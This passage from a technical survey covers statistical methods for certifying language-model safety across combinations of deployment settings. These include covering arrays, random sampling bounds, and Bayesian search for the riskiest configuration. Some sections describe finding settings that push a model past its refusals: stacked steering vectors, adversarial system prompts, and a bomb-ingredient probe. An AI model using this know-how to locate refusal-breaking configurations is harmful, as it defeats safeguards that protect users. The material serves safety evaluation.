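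The researchers measured 254 of them, or one in 37 billion. Two algorithms that cover all pairs, YASA and ICPL, chose 77 and 81 configurations, and the other 96 were chosen at random. Three code-writing models of 3 to 8 billion parameters attempted 164 Python problems ten times under each configuration. The researchers measured energy use, latency (the time taken) and the share of problems solved, but not safety.

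Zine and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the results of configurations outside its training data. R² is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain, and a value of 1 means the predictions are perfect.

| Training configurations | R², energy | R², latency | R², coding accuracy | Average error, coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YASA (pairs) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1 point |
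| ICPL (pairs) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 2 points |
| Random | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 2 points |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 point |

YASA and ICPL both guarantee pairwise coverage, but ICPL's configurations gave much worse predictions of energy than random ones did. Pairwise coverage alone therefore doesn't make a sample good for prediction. The ranking may be partly due to chance, since each method's test set was only a fifth of its data, about 15 to 20 configurations.

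An evaluator could not certify safety this way, although the results are impressive for such a small sample. When τ is 1%, an average error of one percentage point is as large as the whole tolerance. The statistical model was a random forest, which predicts by averaging measured results, so it also could never predict a risk higher than the highest one measured. If none of the measured configurations was dangerous, it would predict that none of the other nine trillion was either.

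A small sample also makes it hard to tell which settings caused a result. Zine and colleagues link a temperature of 1.2 to a 20-point fall in coding accuracy among configurations with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding normally ignores temperature, so the cause may be another setting that the configurations at 1.2 happened to share. An evaluator who finds a failing row in a covering array has the same difficulty. Each row of the example assistant's array contains six pairs of values, and finding the pair that caused the failure means changing the dials back one at a time. About 3% of the configurations in Zine and colleagues' study did not run, because the feature model lacked some constraints.

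### Does the low-order rule hold for neural networks?

Researchers have used combinatorial testing on neural networks for years, mostly to generate varied inputs. One method described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) builds composite images so that every combination of a few object types appears, then checks whether a classifier recognises them all. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the approach assumes most failures come from low-order interactions, and that earlier work focused on covering combinations instead of modelling how they affect behaviour.

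The assumption may not transfer to language models. Kacker and Kuhn explain the pattern in software partly by the branch conditions in code, the "if" statements that decide what runs next. If most faulty code runs only when one or two conditions are met, one or two settings are enough to trigger most faults. In a language model, the steering vector, the system prompt and the mixing weight all act on the same activations, and every reply depends on all three.

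A threshold can turn simple effects into a high-order fault. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request as long as some internal score is above zero. The score starts at 10, and each of four on–off switches lowers it by 3. Turning on any three switches leaves the score at 1, so the model still refuses, but turning on all four lowers it to −2 and the model complies. Eight of the 16 configurations have an odd number of switches on. These eight cover every combination of settings for any three switches, yet the model would pass in all of them. An evaluator who recorded the score instead of a pass or a fail would see it drop by 3 with each switch and could predict the failure. The probability of refusing is a practical substitute for the score, so it is worth recording even when every test passes.

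The most systematic data on combined dials come from Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They built steering vectors, known as persona vectors, for 19 character traits and tested all 171 pairs in Qwen3-8B. A language model scored how strongly each trait appeared, from 0 to 100. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed strong and the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20 points.

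Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. In the dominant and destructive pairs, which made up 63% of the total, at least one trait came out much weaker than its single-vector test would suggest. A third of the 120 pairs that joined two traits the model rarely shows without steering were destructive, but none of the 51 pairs that included a trait the model already shows by default were.

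All of these tests used the same layer and the maximum strength, 2.5, for both vectors. A destructive result could mean that the two traits conflict, or just that two full-strength vectors are too much for the model. The study did not include a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would distinguish these explanations. The study also measured traits rather than safety. But interactions between pairs were so common that an evaluator who tests each steering vector separately should not expect the results to hold when two are used at once.

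The geometry of the vectors accounts for some of this. If two steering vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, adding both moves the activations along the first vector by

α₁ + cα₂.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. When both vectors in a pair are added at strength 1, the expert vector cuts the push towards conciseness from 1 to 0.55, and the empathetic vector raises the push towards a casual tone from 1 to 1.46. An evaluator can calculate these overlaps before running any tests. Interactions between vectors at different layers are harder to predict. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov et al., 2026) explains that a vector added at an early layer shifts the activations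 at later ones, so a second vector acts on activations unlike those used to build it. The paper reports that chaining such vectors quickly made the text incoherent, and that building each new vector from already steered activations largely avoided this.

Combining more than two vectors gives even worse results. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) compared five ways of combining vectors for writing style in two models. With two vectors, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100. With four, most methods no longer produced the requested styles at all. Part of the decline occurs because some of the methods average the vectors, which leaves each of four with only a quarter of its strength. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether three or four vectors interact in ways that pairs do not.

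#### Prompts and sampling settings

Prompts and sampling settings also seem to interact, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *COMPAS*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 118,965 records of two DeepSeek models on 880 programming tasks. Choosing the best prompt alone solved 64.3%, choosing the best sampling settings alone solved 64.9%, and choosing the best combination of the two solved 72.2%.

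A joint search tries more configurations, so its best score tends to be higher even if the dials don't interact. If every configuration solved each task half the time, purely by chance, taking the better of two results on each task would give 75%, and taking the best of four would give 94%. The 72.2% may similarly combine the best choices for different tasks, since it is unlikely to be one configuration's score on all of them. In another comparison on the same 880 tasks, the best single configuration scored only 53.4%, slightly below the default's 54.1%. Measuring the interaction would require four scores on the same tasks: the default, the new prompt alone, the new sampling settings alone, and both.

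Gong and colleagues also applied the same change of prompt and sampling settings to both models. It raised one model's score from 76.3% to 77.2% and lowered the other's from 74.0% to 72.1%, though differences this small could be due to chance.

*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a proper test. It tested Grok 4.1 on 39 difficult mathematics problems at several temperatures. With a plain prompt, the model did best at moderate temperatures, solving 59.0%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it did best at the lowest and highest temperatures. An evaluator who found the best temperature for one prompt would have chosen badly for the other. But with the plain prompt, moderate temperatures were ahead by only 5.2 points, or two problems out of 39.

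#### A covering array checked against a complete grid

The closest thing to JHipster for neural networks is a study by Wan and Wang (November 2026), in *M3-Test*. They asked four models 1,500 questions about images while damaging both the image and the text. They used five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They tested all 20 × 20 = 400 combinations on every question.

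The researchers selected the questions that a model answered correctly both without damage and with each of the 40 single changes. The two Qwen models answered 26% to 29% of these questions incorrectly under at least one combination of changes. On average, an affected question failed under fewer than ten of its 400 combinations. About 90% of the failures recurred when re-run, so most were not random variation.

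Wan and Wang then checked how many affected questions a covering array would have found. They treated the kind and strength of each type of damage as four factors, so covering every pair took 25 combinations. These arrays found 53% to 57% of the affected questions. The simple rule of testing the strongest damage first found 65% to 68% with the same number of combinations, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The learned order did best, which suggests that evaluators should keep detailed results from earlier models, because they show where a new one is likely to fail.

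This is evidence against relying on pairwise coverage for neural networks. However, damaged inputs are not deployment dials, and the study counted questions instead of measuring the risk of each configuration. Fewer than 0.6% of the answers to inputs with combined damage were wrong, so if each combination were a configuration with a tolerance of 1%, the average error rate would be within tolerance. Yet someone who could choose the combination could make the model fail on more than a quarter of the questions.

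### Values between the tested ones

All of these methods assume that each setting has a short list of values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) state that testing all combinations of n factors is equivalent to exhaustive testing only for variables with a small set of discrete values. Options such as MariaDB or Gradle meet this condition, but temperature and steering strength are continuous, so an array that covers every pair, every triple or even the whole grid covers only the values that someone chose. Zine and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen values may hide finer effects.

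One remedy is to test values close to where behaviour is likely to change. In the earlier top-p example, an evaluator would test just above and below a temperature of 0.74, where the risk jumped. This helps only with changes that the evaluator can predict.

The evaluator can also let each row of the array stand for a range of values instead of a single one. In the 50-row array, every steering strength appears in ten rows. The evaluator can replace the ten uses of 0.5 with different random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and do the same for the other ranges. The array then tests 50 steering strengths instead of five without adding configurations. Temperature can vary in the same way. Mixing weights take more work to vary, because each new value needs a new merged model. The evaluator should also add the two ends of each range, since a random value will almost never fall exactly on 0 or 1.

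The full grid was certain to miss the dangerous band between steering strengths of 0.55 and 0.65. The 50 varied rows would miss it only 0.3% of the time, because 20 of them fall in the two ranges that the band overlaps and each of those has a one-in-four chance of landing inside it. But if the band is dangerous with only one of the ten prompts, only the two of those rows that use that prompt can detect it, and the array would miss it 56% of the time. Achieving the 0.3% miss rate for every prompt would take 50 rows per prompt, or 500 configurations.

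## Drawing configurations at random

An evaluator can also pick the value of every dial at random, rather than randomising values inside the rows of a covering array. Unlike a covering array, random draws do not guarantee that every pair of settings is tested. But they let the evaluator put an upper bound on the share of the configuration space that is unsafe, with a known probability that the bound is wrong. They also work for continuous dials without a grid.

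### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a share p of the permitted configurations is unsafe, and that the evaluator can recognise an unsafe one whenever it comes up. One random draw misses the unsafe configurations with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than some limit ε, that probability is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep it at or below δ, the evaluator needs

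n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so 299 draws are enough. If all 299 pass, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the configurations are unsafe. The 95% describes the method, not this particular assistant, and means that an assistant with more than 1% of its configurations unsafe would pass less than 5% of the time.

Raising the confidence level adds relatively few draws. For the same 1% limit, 99% confidence takes 459 draws and 99.9% takes 688. Tightening the limit adds many more, because n is roughly 3/ε at 95% confidence, so lowering ε to 0.1% takes 2,995 draws.

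The number of dials does not appear in the formula, so the evaluator needs 299 draws whether an assistant has three dials or three hundred. The draws must be independent, but the evaluator can divide them equally among the ten system prompts, for example by drawing 30 configurations for each. The guarantee still holds, because dividing the draws this way never raises the probability of drawing no unsafe configuration.

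### When some draws fail

An evaluator who finds one unsafe configuration among 299 can use a Clopper–Pearson interval, a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n draws, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. When k is 0, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which is the zero-failure rule.

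| Unsafe configurations found | Upper limit after 299 draws (95% confidence) | Draws needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of draws, n, before starting. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 draws, finds one failure, and adds another 174 in the hope of reaching 473 with no more failures. If evaluators can extend the test this way, an assistant with 1% of its configurations unsafe would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

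"95% confidence" can also refer to a two-sided interval, which splits δ between a lower and an upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Reaching an upper limit of 1% with a two-sided interval takes 368 clean draws, so a certificate should specify which kind of interval it uses.

Zine, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Configure LLM Inference*, used the same reasoning to check a program that finds language-model settings in public code. For each of three software tools, they inspected 60 of the program's detections by hand, which gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if 5% of all detections are wrong. They found no errors for vLLM, one for OpenAI's tool and five for Hugging Face Transformers. If the samples were random, the one-sided 95% upper limits on the error rates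 are 4.9%, 7.7% and 16.7%.

### Origins in control engineering

Control engineers developed this use of random sampling in the 1990s. An autopilot, for example, has to keep an aircraft stable even though its designer knows some physical quantities only to within a range. Checking every combination of values often takes too much computation. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene treated the uncertain quantities as random and derived a bound on how many samples an engineer needs (*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, 1997). Khargonekar and Tikku derived the same bound independently.

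Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, give an example with four uncertain parameters. The system is unstable when the first parameter is exactly 0.01, so a box around zero that contains only stable systems must extend less than 0.01 in each direction. They drew 4,603 random points from a box extending 0.5 in each direction, and all were stable. They concluded with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of this larger box is unstable, although its volume is over six million times that of the small one. The unstable points in the larger box, where the first parameter is 0.01, form a slice with no thickness, so random draws will practically never hit them.

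The rule needs few samples because it is used to answer a narrow question. By contrast, Bai and colleagues' general formula requires 18,445 draws to estimate the unsafe share, whatever it is, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

The rule also applies when the threshold is the worst result in the sample rather than a value chosen in advance. If an evaluator could measure R(c) exactly in 299 random configurations and the highest value was 0.7%, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of all configurations have a risk above 0.7%.

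A developer can sometimes use the same draws to choose a safety limit. Suppose some of 299 uniformly random configurations fail, the lowest steering strength among the failures is 0.5, and the developer caps the strength just below that. Let t be the strength below which unsafe configurations make up 1% of the original space. The cap can exceed t only if all 299 draws missed the unsafe configurations below t, which happens less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the unsafe configurations still permitted make up at most 1% of the original space. Since the cap removed half the space, they could make up as much as 2% of what remains.

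The scenario approach extends this idea to more complicated designs. The designer draws conditions at random, picks the best design that satisfies all of them, and calculates a limit on the probability that the design will violate a new condition. In *Uncertain convex programs* (2005), Calafiore and Campi studied this for convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Campi and Garatti later obtained exact results for one class of these problems in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*.

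A single cap on steering strength meets the convexity condition, but separate caps on strength and temperature do not. Suppose a configuration failed with strength and temperature both at 0.5. Capping strength at 0.4 and temperature at 1 excludes it, and so does swapping the two caps. Averaging the two designs sets both caps at 0.7, which allows the failed configuration again. A developer who tunes several limits at once can avoid this problem by testing the final design on 299 fresh draws.

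### Average risk and the share of unsafe configurations

Engineers can usually calculate whether a particular system is stable, but an evaluator of a language model has to estimate R(c) from outputs. "299 clean draws" can therefore support two different claims.

Suppose the evaluator collects one output from each of 299 random configurations, with a new random prompt each time. The probability that an output fails is the average of R(c) over the space, so if all 299 outputs are clean, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the average risk is at most 1%. If the average is at most 1%, configurations that fail at least 60% of the time make up no more than 1.7% of the space, though many others could still be unsafe at lower failure rates.

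To put a limit on the share of configurations that are unsafe, the evaluator has to judge each drawn configuration separately, which takes many outputs. Requiring 299 clean outputs from each one would be too strict, because a configuration with a risk of only 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The evaluator could instead collect 1,500 outputs from each and allow up to eight failures. A configuration with a risk above 1% would then pass less than 4% of the time, and one with a risk of 0.1% would almost always pass. If all 299 configurations pass, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.04% of the space is unsafe. The limit is slightly above 1% because the test occasionally passes an unsafe configuration.

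That plan takes 448,500 outputs, compared with 299 for the claim about average risk. Extremely reliable assistants can be tested with fewer outputs. If a test takes one output from each of 29,956 random configurations and finds no failures, the average risk is at most 0.01%, so no more than 1% of configurations can have a risk above 1%. But an assistant with a risk of 0.1% in every configuration, well within the tolerance, would produce about 30 failures in that test.

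### Small unsafe pockets

Suppose the example assistant is unsafe only when the mixing weight, steering strength and temperature each fall within a particular tenth of their range. This pocket takes up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the space. The chance that at least one of 299 random configurations lands in it is 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 26%. If the pocket exists under only one of the ten system prompts, it takes up 0.01% of the space and the chance falls to about 3%.

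The required number of draws depends on how many dials confine the pocket:

| Dials that must each be in a particular tenth | Share of the space | Draws for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

The zero-failure rule does not depend on the number of dials because it limits only the share of the space that fails. But a pocket of failures with a fixed width in each dial becomes a smaller share of the space as dials are added, so the same number of draws is more likely to miss it. Bai and colleagues likewise note that, except in unusual problems, the number of draws needed to land close to the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The highest risk in a sample of 299 may therefore be far below the highest risk in the space.

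An evaluator who draws a configuration from the pocket can still miss the failure if they collect only one output from it. If configurations in the 0.1% pocket fail 60% of the time, an evaluator who collects one output from each of 299 randomly drawn configurations has only a 16% chance of observing a failure from the pocket.

A random sample that misses a small group of harmful settings may be acceptable for ordinary users, because few of them will choose those settings, but not when someone is searching for one.

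### Which distribution to draw from

A share of the configuration space has no meaning until the evaluator specifies how to draw configurations from it. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme distributions for the same system. The unsafe share is 0% under the distribution that never draws an unsafe configuration and 100% under the one that draws only unsafe configurations.

An obvious choice is to draw configurations in proportion to how often people use them. The best public evidence on developers' choices comes from Zine and colleagues, who extracted settings from 5,398 code repositories in September 2026. Of the temperatures set for OpenAI's tool, 27.5% were 0, 17.4% were 0.7 and 9.7% were 1. For vLLM, 32.9% were 0. Uniform draws would leave out 0, the most common temperature for both tools, so the evaluator should test it separately.

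These figures measure how often settings appear in code, not how often they are used. Each temperature counts at most once per repository, however many requests the program handles. The data leave out private code and defaults that developers did not write down, and the researchers could not determine the values of 22.9% of the settings they found. An evaluator with access to a product's logs could measure its use much better.

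Past use is also of limited help in predicting new combinations. Among configurations with several options, 57% to 62% of the distinct sets of options appeared in only one repository, depending on the tool. This count ignores the values given to the options, so the full settings must vary even more.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) argue for uniform sampling. They studied requests to rewrite text, and point out that chat logs contain many requests for longer, more formal text but few for shorter, more formal text. Their test therefore spreads its requests evenly over combinations of reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary and length.

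The rare combinations were harder for Llama-3.3-70B, which made text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read, and did worse when a request moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions. A test that followed common use would have given those requests little weight. The study varied users' requests and not the model's dials, but the same problem could arise with dials, since an unusual pair of settings may be rare in the logs and also make the model behave badly.

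There is also a mathematical case for uniform draws. According to Bai and colleagues, Barmish and Lagoa (1997) proved in *The uniform distribution* that uniform draws give the lowest probability of a good result among a class of symmetric distributions with independent parameters. If the result is satisfactory with uniform draws, it can be expected to be at least as good with the other distributions in the class. But the proof requires the good region to be convex and symmetric about the centre, which Bai and colleagues note is generally false. For example, a safe region is not convex if a dangerous band lies in the middle of the steering range. *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, a later paper by Lagoa and Barmish, replaces a single, rather arbitrary distribution with a class of distributions.

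The meaning of "uniform" also depends on the scale used. Suppose users move a slider s from 0 to 1, and the software sets the steering strength to α = s². A dangerous range from α = 0.55 to 0.65 contains 10% of uniform draws of α but only 6.5% of uniform draws of s. System prompts have no natural scale. The evaluator can draw uniformly from the ten permitted prompts, but not from all the prompts that a business might write.

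Drawing configurations based on how often they are used limits the problems that people are likely to meet now, while drawing them uniformly gives rare settings a fair chance of being tested, so neither method replaces the other. An evaluator with the resources for both should report the two sets of results separately.

### When use changes

A guarantee based on random draws holds for the distribution that the evaluator used. If people start choosing different settings, the limit can still hold in a weaker form. Suppose no group of configurations becomes more than w times as common as it was in the evaluator's draws. The unsafe share can then grow by at most the same factor:

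new unsafe share ≤ w × old unsafe share.

Suppose the evaluator drew the ten system prompts equally often and showed that at most 1% of configurations were unsafe. A new product then sends half its traffic through one of those prompts and uses the other dials as before. That prompt is now five times as common, so the limit rises to 5%. If all the traffic goes through it, the limit is 10%. If every request uses one exact setting of the continuous dials, which is close to what happened with Grok in July 2025, w is infinite and the guarantee gives no protection.

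An evaluator who kept the individual results can also estimate average risk under the new pattern of use by weighting each result according to how much more or less common its configuration has become. Chang and colleagues use such weights to make an uneven set of training examples count as if it were uniform. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few results have most of the total weight, and reweighting cannot help with settings that had no chance of being drawn originally.

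### Random sampling for language models

Researchers have applied these methods mainly to prompts and replies. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. The evaluator represents a set of situations as a graph, such as one linking questions by topic, and the program draws parts of it at random and turns them into prompts. It then calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval from the replies. In one test, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. Lumos makes the distribution explicit, so others can inspect or change it, but the evaluator still has to decide which situations to include.

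*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the model's failure probability for each drawn prompt, instead of estimating it from a sample of replies. It builds a tree of possible replies and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one. The probability of each branch comes from the model, and an automatic test passes or fails each finished reply. If finished replies with a combined probability of 60% pass and others with 15% fail, the remaining 25% is undecided, so the failure probability must be between 15% and 40%.

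The researchers call a prompt risky if its failure probability is above 10%. To measure what they call distributional risk, they drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with an adversarial system prompt. They then used the number of prompts that BEAVER had shown to be risky to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the proportion of risky prompts. For each of five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy task were risky, with 95% confidence. In the toxicity task, the lower limits were 14% and 26% for two Qwen3 models and 83% to 90% for the other three.

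This comes close to limiting the share of unsafe configurations, since the system prompt is an adjustable setting and BEAVER judges each draw separately. But BEAVER counts pairs of a request and a system prompt, while R(c) for a system prompt would be an average over many requests. So 42% of pairs being risky does not mean that 42% of system prompts are unsafe.

BEAVER is also better at showing danger than safety when many prompts remain undecided. In the insecure-code task, it classified 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's 300 prompts as risky and 19 as safe, and left 161 undecided. Wadhwa and colleagues count undecided prompts as not risky, which keeps their lower limit on the number of risky prompts valid. An evaluator who wanted an upper limit would have to count the undecided prompts as risky, which would give 281 of the 300.

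Nazeri and colleagues study a single prompt whose harmful replies may be too rare to find by sampling. They also explore a tree of replies, but favour branches whose activations point in a harmful direction. They build this direction in the same way as a steering vector. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find gives a lower limit on the failure probability. The limit remains valid even if the direction predicts harm poorly, because missing some harmful replies only makes the total lower.

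In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive for a bomb, and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three ingredients. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and a temperature of 1.0, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and gave an interval of 0% to 5.2% for the failure probability. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. At a temperature of 0.2, with the same top-k of 10, the proven minimum was about 4 in 10¹⁹. The gap suggests that temperature matters a great deal for this prompt, but both true probabilities could be much higher than these lower limits, so the limits cannot prove that effect or certify that the model is safe.

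### Forecasting failures that the sample did not contain

A model that answers billions of requests will receive prompts far more likely to trigger unwanted behaviour than any in a test of a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad these prompts will be. They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

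Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, in the upper tail, −ln Q(n) approximately follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in ten thousand for n = 1,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 6.1 for n = 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and 4.1 for n = 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts might produce no harmful replies, even though this calculation predicts that about one prompt in 100,000 would elicit them more than once in 60 attempts.

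They fitted the line to the ten highest results in each test set. In tests about dangerous substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the worst result 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and grading full replies.

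The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. They are useful for deciding whether to investigate further but, unlike the zero-failure rule, they carry no guarantee. An evaluator could try the same calculation on the values of R(c) from random configurations. It would work only if risk rises towards its worst values in a regular way, and a small group of high-risk configurations that none of the draws had hit might be undetectable from the ten highest results.

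In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) reach rare behaviour in stages instead of extrapolating. To study excessively long replies, for example, they keep the prompts that produced the longest ones, generate variations and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the top tenth, the last group represents one prompt in a thousand. The method requires a graded result, such as length, because a pass or fail does not show whether a prompt is getting closer to failure. It works with as few as 200 evaluations, but the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

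The methods differ in what they vary and what they keep fixed:

| Method | Varies | Keeps fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumos, by Chaudhary and colleagues | Prompts | The model and its settings | Interval for the rate of acceptable replies |
| BEAVER, by Wadhwa and colleagues | Requests and system prompts | Weights, a temperature of 1 and a maximum reply length of 16 or 32 tokens | Lower limit on the share of risky prompts |
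| Tree search, by Nazeri and colleagues | Replies | One prompt, the temperature, top-k and a maximum of 128 tokens | Lower limit on the failure probability |
| Forecasting, by Jones and colleagues | Prompts | The model and the prompt distribution | Prediction for a larger number of prompts |
| Staged sampling, by Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | The model, with greedy decoding | Estimated probability of extreme behaviour |

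None of them draws mixing weights, steering strengths or temperatures at random. The zero-failure rule and Clopper–Pearson intervals would work in the same way if an evaluator also drew these settings at random.

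## Searching for the worst configuration

Random draws often miss a small unsafe pocket, partly because no draw makes use of the results before it. In a search, the evaluator looks at which configurations have failed most so far and chooses the next test accordingly. The target is the configuration with the highest risk:

c* = argmax R(c), taken over every permitted c.

Sending n prompts to a configuration and counting the failures gives an estimate of its risk, R̂(c), with a standard error of √(R(c)(1 − R(c))/n). For a risk of 5% and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. Each such estimate also requires 1,000 graded outputs and, for a new mixing weight, a new merged model.

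### From grids to evolutionary search

With a grid, the evaluator doesn't have to guess where the worst configuration is, but uses as many prompts on unlikely areas as on likely ones. Hill climbing is more selective. The evaluator starts at a random configuration, moves one dial a little, keeps the change if the failure rate rises, and stops when no small change raises it further. The result may not be the worst configuration overall, so the evaluator repeats the search from other random starting points.

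If an unsafe pocket fills 0.1% of the space and sits at the top of a slope covering 5% of it, 59 random restarts have a 95% chance of including at least one that begins on the slope. At 20 tests per climb, the search tests 1,180 configurations, while purely random draws need 2,995 for the same chance of finding the pocket. The saving disappears if the pocket has no slope around it, or if the slope is so gentle that noise hides it.

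Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate slopes instead of measuring them. Let F(y) be 1 if output y fails the test and 0 if it passes. For steering strength, the slope of the risk is

dR/dα = average of F(y) × d log p_α(y)/dα,

where p_α(y) is the probability of the output and the average runs over prompts and outputs. The same formula works for the mixing weight and the temperature. But if none of the sampled outputs fails, the estimated slope is zero and gives no direction. The evaluator can then follow the probability of a harmful opening such as "Sure", which the model computes even when it never writes the word. For temperature, the slope of log p_i is (z̄ − z_i)/T², where z̄ is the average score of the tokens, weighted by probability. In the earlier three-token example, this is about 1.58 for "Sure" at T = 1, and raising the temperature to 1.1 increases its probability from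 9.0% to 10.4%.

A choice among ten system prompts has no gradient, so an evaluator using gradient-based search has to repeat the search for each prompt. Evolutionary search handles continuous and discrete settings together. The evaluator might test 30 random configurations, keep the ten riskiest, and create 20 new ones by combining their settings and making small changes. Over many rounds, the population moves towards higher risk. Some configurations can survive because they scored as risky by chance, so the evaluator should test the survivors again in each round.

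### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits cases where each test is expensive enough to justify some calculation before choosing the next one. It fits a cheap statistical model of the risk, called a surrogate, to all the results so far. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ(c) and an uncertainty σ(c) for every configuration, tested or not. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, give the standard formulas, which for a constant prior mean m are

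μ(c) = m + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(c) = k(c, c) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k.

Here y lists the measured risks, m is the risk the evaluator expects before testing, and s is the standard error of a measurement. The kernel k(c, c′) sets how closely the risks of two configurations should agree. The matrix K contains its values for every pair of tested configurations, and the vector k contains its values between c and each tested configuration. Nearby results therefore affect a prediction more than distant ones, and uncertainty grows in the gaps between tested configurations.

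The evaluator then uses μ and σ to choose the next test, following an acquisition rule. One common rule is to pick the configuration with the highest μ + 1.96σ, which can be high because the predicted risk is high or because the prediction is uncertain. Another, expected improvement, is to pick the configuration with the largest expected increase over the highest risk found so far. The evaluator runs the test, refits the surrogate and repeats.

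### Mapping the boundary of the safe region

A developer deciding which settings to permit needs to know where the safe region ends more than which setting is most dangerous. Finding that boundary is called level-set estimation. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding the camera angles or brightness levels at which an image model stays above a required accuracy.

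The straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues introduced in 2005, tests wherever

1.96σ − |μ − τ|

is largest. The score is high where the prediction is uncertain or close to the tolerance. According to *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (2019), Bryan and colleagues found that it outperformed the other rules they tried. If the score is negative, the tolerance lies outside the range μ ± 1.96σ, and the surrogate gives less than a 2.5% chance that the true risk is on the other side. The evaluator can then label the configuration as safe or unsafe without testing it.

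As an example, take a single dial, the steering strength, with a tolerance of 5%. The evaluator expects a risk of about 5%, give or take 4 points, and uses the kernel 16 exp(−(α − α′)²/(2ℓ²)) with a length scale ℓ of 0.4. Each test has 1,000 prompts and a standard error of 0.7 points. The first two tests find a risk of 1% at α = 0 and 9% at α = 1. The straddle score is 6.1 at 0.5 and only 1.8 at 0.25 and 0.75, so the evaluator tests 0.5 next and finds 3%. The surrogate now gives these values, with μ and σ in percentage points:

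| α | μ | σ | Straddle score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.7 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | Safe |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Undecided |
| 0.65 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | Undecided |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Undecided |
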